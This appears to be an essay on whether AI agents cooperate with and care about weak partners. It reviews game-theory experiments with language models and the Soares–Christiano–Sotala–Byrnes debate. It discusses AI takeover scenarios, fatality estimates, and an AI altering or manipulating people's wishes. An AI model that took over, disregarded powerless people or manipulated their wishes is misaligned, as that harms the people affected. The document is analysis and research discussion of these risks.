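*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) returned to this method with three models and compared two kinds of feedback. One added a score for the model's action to its payoff in the game. The other added a score that a second language model gave to the model's stated reasoning. The second kind is not necessarily closer to training a motive, because a model can learn to write good reasons without acting on them. Nobody had checked the scores against human moral judgments.

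Researchers can also train a model on examples of a motive. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for two types of player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one side moves first, and trained copies of GPT-4o on those moves. One type was selfish, and the other was *homo moralis*, an economists' model of a person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Such a player can cooperate without valuing her partner's reward, because she considers how well she herself would do if her partner followed the same rule.

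In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models without special training often failed to make the moral choice in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, particularly when it reduced their own payoff. The descriptions of the games made clear which choice was moral.

### Human text, famous games and wording

A language model that cooperates may be imitating people. Its training text includes many characters who keep promises, share food and regret betraying their friends, so it can produce a cooperative answer without any reward for cooperating. The text probably also contains many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including the advice to play tit-for-tat. Unfamiliar settings such as those of Yadav and colleagues make a model less likely to rely on these discussions, but it can still respond to a request for help as people usually do.

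Small changes in presentation also affect the results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that models cooperated differently when the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma were larger or smaller. An agent that gave its partner's reward a constant weight α would play the same way at any scale, so this counts against the idea that these models do so. Rabin's reciprocators also become less willing to cooperate as the stakes rise, so the result doesn't show that the models' cooperation is an accident of wording.

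The labels a prompt gives players may matter as much as the payoffs. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) gave four agents roles such as "Industrialist" and tried seven versions of the prompt, including one that instructed them to put their numerical payoff first. If a model plays an industrialist as a polluter because that is how industrialists behave in stories, changing the payoffs may have little effect.

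Changing a prompt's wording can easily change the goal by accident. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the same public goods game in two ways, with each token in the pot returning 0.4 to each of four players. The cooperative prompt calls the other players teammates and says that everyone does better when the team contributes more. The competitive prompt calls them rivals and also tells the model to maximise its own earnings. If contributions differed between the prompts, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the word "rivals" or the instruction.

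A better test would train copies of one model on separate, pooled and opposed payoffs, with the same neutral wording for each. Each copy would then play an unfamiliar game for its own reward, with partners it had never met. In some rounds, it would have the chance to help a partner who could not return the favour or tell anyone about it. Without these rounds, a copy that valued its partners' reward might make the same moves as one that had learned to expect repayment.

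## Whether kindness reaches those who cannot repay

Clara clears the steps of a housebound stranger, who can't do the same for her and couldn't punish her for leaving them icy. The accounts of cooperation disagree most about partners like this, because a self-interested agent gains nothing by helping them.

### Who helps a powerless partner

Suppose A has a reward of 10 and a much weaker agent, W, has 0. A can give up 1 so that W gains 3. W can't return the favour, retaliate, or tell anyone what A did. Reciprocity works through an agent's later rewards. W can't affect A's later rewards, so helping leaves A 1 worse off however much A cares about the future. If W had something A wanted, A would have no reason not to take it.

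The other accounts make different predictions.

| What A cares about or how it reasons | Does A help W? |
|---|---|
| Rabin's returned kindness | No. W has no choices, so its kindness is 0 and A maximises its own reward |
| Sugden's mutual benefit | No. W has no part to play that would benefit A |
| Bacharach's group identification | Yes, if A counts W as one of "us" |
| A fixed weight on W's reward | Yes, if α is above 1/3 |
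| A dislike of being ahead | Yes, if the penalty g is above 1/4, until W catches up |
| Bayesian Reciprocator's concern for its own type | Yes, if A thinks W is more than 1/3 likely to be its own type |
| Commitment | Yes, if A has made a promise or follows a rule that covers W |

Whether several of these agents help W depends on how they classify it. A Bayesian Reciprocator that starts with a belief of 0.5 would keep helping, because W never does anything to change that belief. It would stop if it knew that W could not value anyone.

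People sometimes help when they expect nothing back, as the anonymous students in Yamamoto and Hashimoto's experiment did. But those students thought their partners were people much like themselves, which W may not be.

### Why a different mind might not be kind

Some AI researchers expect machines far more capable than people, often called superintelligences. Such a machine might have no use for our work and no fear of our retaliation, which would put all of us in W's position. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gives four reasons to doubt that it would be kind:

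1. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children. A reputation for honesty could have done the same work, and so could a mind whose intentions others could easily read.
2. Human kindness depends on many details, such as how far we adopt other people's goals, how long our patience lasts and which kinds of cheating we notice. A mind that differed in these details might not seem kind to us at all.
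3. People probably understand others with the same mental machinery that they use to understand themselves, which may be why imagining someone's pain can hurt. An AI that works differently might understand our pain without being troubled by it.
4. An AI that examined its own values might discard its kindness. If it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it could resolve the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or to no one.

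The first reason has some experimental support. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated with their equals without any concern for them, and extorted weaker partners. The other three reasons rest mainly on analogies with human evolution and psychology. Soares grants that his specific examples are implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind works can lead to large differences in what it comes to value.

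Critics agree that rerunning something like evolution would be an unreliable way to produce kindness, but they think designers have another option. Whatever made people kind in the past, their kindness now depends on how their brains work, and researchers could study that and build something similar. If empathy requires an agent to model itself and others in the same way, designers can build an agent that does. Mohamed and colleagues did this on a small scale, although they also had to give the agents a social preference. A researcher could test the third reason by training some agents with one model for themselves and others, and some with separate models, then comparing how much reward each group needs to help W.

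Critics respond to the fourth reason by arguing that an agent that values kindness, and approves of valuing it, would try to avoid changes that would remove it. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her children, even if it made her life easier. This seems right for values that an agent already endorses, but it doesn't explain how an agent would come to endorse a weak, patchy kindness. We have no direct evidence about superintelligences. In a smaller experiment, researchers could train an agent to be kind only to partners it can see, let it choose its successor's goals, and check whether the successor's kindness was broader or had disappeared.

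Optimists also point to language models, which learn from human writing, including a good deal of kindness. Sceptics reply that a model can produce kind words for reasons quite unlike a person's. Experiments on how language models play games haven't yet settled the question.

### How much kindness would be enough

In a reply to Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist. He measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend helping them get what they want. People care about powerless creatures "not much, just a little bit", he writes, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on them. We kill cows because it gets us something we want, but we wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain.

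Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. But he disagrees with the claim that an AI would almost certainly have no kindness, or less than a trillionth, and he gives several reasons.

An AI that gave away a tiny share of its resources would hardly fall behind its competitors. If it gave away a millionth of them in each round of growth, then after a thousand rounds it would be only about 0.1% behind an AI that gave nothing but otherwise grew at the same rate.

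He also expects minds to have many different preferences, which gives kindness many chances to appear. If each preference had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, a mind with 100 preferences would have about a 10% chance of having at least one kind preference, and a mind with 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. These figures depend heavily on the preferences being independent. If they all came from a single training goal, having more of them might not help.

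Finally, humans, the only highly intelligent minds we can observe, do care a little about the weak. Soares thinks this resulted from many accidents of human history. Christiano replies that other minds would have accidents of their own, and that AI training often rewards a system for seeming kind to people. But he finds one counterargument persuasive: evolution shaped our kindness before we were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable, so an AI would eventually stop being kind if kindness often reduced its reward in training.

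The evidence here is a sample of one species, and neither side knows how common kindness is among possible minds.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing the Earth from catastrophic industrial damage would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. An AI willing to use a millionth would have at least a thousand times what it needed. One willing to use only a trillionth might not have enough, though it could perhaps keep people alive in shelters, which would take fewer resources. According to the same essay, such slight concern would probably not prevent deaths from other causes. Christiano mentions one of these, conflict during the takeover.

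However, an agent that cares slightly about people may still spend nothing on them. Suppose an AI gains 1 from each unit of resources it uses for its own goals, and the first unit it spends on people would be worth 10,000 to them. If it gives their good a weight α of 0.001, that unit is worth 10 to it, so it helps. If α is 0.00001, the unit is worth only 0.1, so it spends nothing on them. Christiano's measure avoids this problem because it is based on the share of resources the agent would actually spend, but we can't work out that share just from knowing that the agent cares slightly.

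### Caring in the wrong way

Soares's main reply is about the kind of caring an AI would have. He accepts that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could satisfy the wishes of all fish for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise prefer improving us to satisfying the preferences we have now.

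Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Soares and Yudkowsky use these examples to illustrate the many ways an AI could care a little, not to predict what one would do. They add that an AI's preferences would affect one another. Many people who want to preserve nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly alter us.

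Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness seem harder than it is. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. You don't need a perfect theory of what they would want after long reflection to notice that they would rather not die. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and change them instead of killing them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, and wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

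Christiano has the better case on the narrow question of killing, because a helper that checks whether its help is welcome can avoid the worst mistakes. But Soares is more convincing about long-term change, where each person's consent may depend on what the helper has already done.

A researcher could test part of this by giving an AI control of a large simulated economy that contains a few powerless creatures. The researcher would record how much the AI spent on the creatures as the cost rose, and whether the creatures preferred its help to being left alone. The results would show whether the amount and the quality of care go together, but not what a superintelligence would do.

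### Whether understanding others leads to caring

Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) is more hopeful. It starts from how people coordinate without speaking. Two people carrying a table across a room usually take the ends that keep their total walking distance short, which requires each to imagine what the other would want or agree to. Similarly, we know without thinking how other customers in a shop would react if we began to undress.

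According to the hypothesis, kindness needs only one more component, which makes it rewarding to think of the other person getting what they want, according to our mental simulation of them. For example, Sotala has a friend who collects dolls. He doesn't care about dolls, but he enjoys the thought of her finding a new one. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know, so that he could stop looking for dolls and find out what she liked instead.

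An AI that follows instructions well also has to predict what people want. Sotala therefore suggests that making AI more capable might also give it most of what it needs to be kind. He agrees with Soares that the rules for when people feel kind, envious or afraid are accidents of our history, but thinks the basic motive is simple.

Sotala's example of a servant and a despot shows how much depends on the extra component. Even if they hate each other, each has to predict what the other wants, the servant to avoid punishment and the despot to know what the servant will do. Morri and colleagues showed this experimentally with role-swapping agents that could use the same estimate to help or to harm.

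Steven Byrnes, who studies how social instincts might work in brains and AI, replied to Sotala that the extra component is the hard part. He argued that a capable AI will also understand the idea of not killing everyone, so we could just as well say that we only need to make it value that idea. Designers would have to identify which of the AI's thoughts were simulations of what someone wanted, and make sure it handled difficult cases sensibly, such as someone who was drunk or brainwashed. Sotala answered that an AI trained to predict and please people might develop the component naturally, much as language models developed a grasp of language that few expected, but he said he did not know what design or reward would produce this.

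The hypothesis rests mostly on introspection and analogy. Sotala also mentions that infants seem to want to do what others want, and that animals learn faster once they realise that somebody is training them. Neither observation shows that the extra component would be easy to add to a machine. A researcher could test the hypothesis by training some agents to predict their partners' wishes in coordination games and others to predict something unrelated, then giving both groups a small reward for helping one kind of weak agent. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should learn to help faster and be more willing to help other kinds of weak agent.

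Sotala also warns that an AI might learn to fulfil the wishes of one person or a small group and care about nobody else, as when A harmed C for B's sake.

### Wishes that the helper can change

Even if an AI wanted to fulfil everyone's wishes, the result might not be kind. Suppose Mia wants to play the violin well, which would take years of lessons. Three helpers could all claim to care about her wishes:

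- The first tries to satisfy whatever she wants at each moment. If it could alter her wishes, it might make her want to hum, which she can already do.
- The second tries to satisfy only the wishes that she has today. It would keep arranging lessons long after she had lost interest in the violin.
- The third also respects her wish to change her mind for her own reasons, so it would neither manipulate her nor hold her to her old plans.

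A friend with ordinary human powers would probably offer to help Mia find a teacher in all three cases, so we couldn't tell which kind of helper he was. The differences appear only when the helper is powerful enough to change what she wants or to fix her life around what she wants now. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence about what a powerful one would do.

Giving people more options doesn't avoid the problem, since the easiest way to increase Mia's options might be to rebuild her as a far more capable being with different goals. A powerful AI could instead leave her as she is and use its own abilities on her behalf, which might be easier and less risky. But an objective that measures only her options doesn't require the AI to protect her goals.

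This objection follows from what the objectives reward, so it doesn't depend on an analogy with people. It doesn't establish whether training would produce such objectives, but an experiment could test that. Suppose W likes apples, and a helper learns to bring them from the far side of a grid. The researcher then adds a button that makes W want the stones at its feet. A helper that cared only about satisfying W's current wishes would press the button, while one that respected W's own development would keep fetching apples.

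### Whether kindness has to be rewarded

Byrnes also doubts that an AI would become kind just because other agents were present while it trained. He means systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan for reward. Such a system learns from experience how other agents behave, but its ultimate goals depend on its reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards.

People who grow up around pocket calculators learn to use and repair them, but don't come to love them. Brewers keep their yeast healthy because they need it to make beer. If AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, had trained with other players, it would similarly have learned to predict them, but not to be kind to them.

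One critic objected that a player wins at Go only if the other loses. The critic suggested that if AlphaZero had shared the board with an agent that only wanted to arrange the stones in a smiley face, it might have learned to win while leaving room for the face. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero would have no reason to leave room unless the other agent could take revenge.

The examples of calculators and yeast are only analogies, but experiments support part of the claim. Independent learners usually defect in social dilemmas despite training with other agents, and the selfish agents that do learn to cooperate tend to do so because their partners can respond. The claim is weaker as a prediction about behaviour. An agent that has learned to return favours may not have learned to tell which partners can repay it, and so may help some who can't. Further training could remove this help.

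Byrnes allows for two other routes to kindness. An AI might learn it by imitating human writing, though he takes no position on whether it would. Or researchers might evolve a reward function instead of writing one, which he thinks is possible but too expensive to be likely. Wang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by evolving agents' preferences. But preferences selected by each agent's own reward worked well only when cooperators mostly met one another, and that condition does not help W.

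### Training with partners who cannot repay

A 2026 proposal addresses the same worry about reciprocity with a different remedy. It argues that agents trained only with partners who can repay them will learn a kind of cooperation that fails when a superintelligence no longer needs people. It therefore recommends including weak beings in training, such as a "silent turtle" that can never return a favour and a "fierce Chihuahua" that is hostile whatever the agent does. The proposal rests on intuition rather than experiment. Its author thinks an AI will never learn unconditional compassion unless it trains with animals, which are weaker than people and even less able to repay it.

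Adding the turtle is not enough. Suppose helping it lowers an agent's reward by 1 and brings nothing in return. Each time the agent helps, training makes it less likely to do so again, and it learns to distinguish turtles from partners who can return the help. It could end up less kind to the weak than an agent that had never met any. If the agent instead receives half of the turtle's reward, and its help raises that reward by 3, the agent gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and learns to help. So the proposal can work only if the agent's reward includes the turtle's welfare, which is what Byrnes would say.

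An experiment could compare three groups of agents that all train with ordinary partners. The researcher would then stop all training, introduce an unfamiliar weak creature, such as a snail, and give the agents a chance to help it at a small loss to themselves, with nobody watching.

| Turtles in training | What reciprocity and reward alone predict for the snail |
|---|---|
| None | Some help, if the habit of cooperating carries over by mistake |
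| Present, but their good doesn't count towards the agent's reward | Little or no help |
| Present, and their good counts towards the agent's reward | Help, if the agent learned more than a rule about turtles |

The third group matters most. If its agents helped turtles but ignored snails, they would have learned only which creatures used to bring them reward. If they also helped snails, and worked out that snails need damp leaves rather than what turtles like, they would seem to have learned to care about the weak more generally. The researcher could then replace the snail with a small creature that keeps biting the agents but can't hurt them, and see whether they still leave it food.
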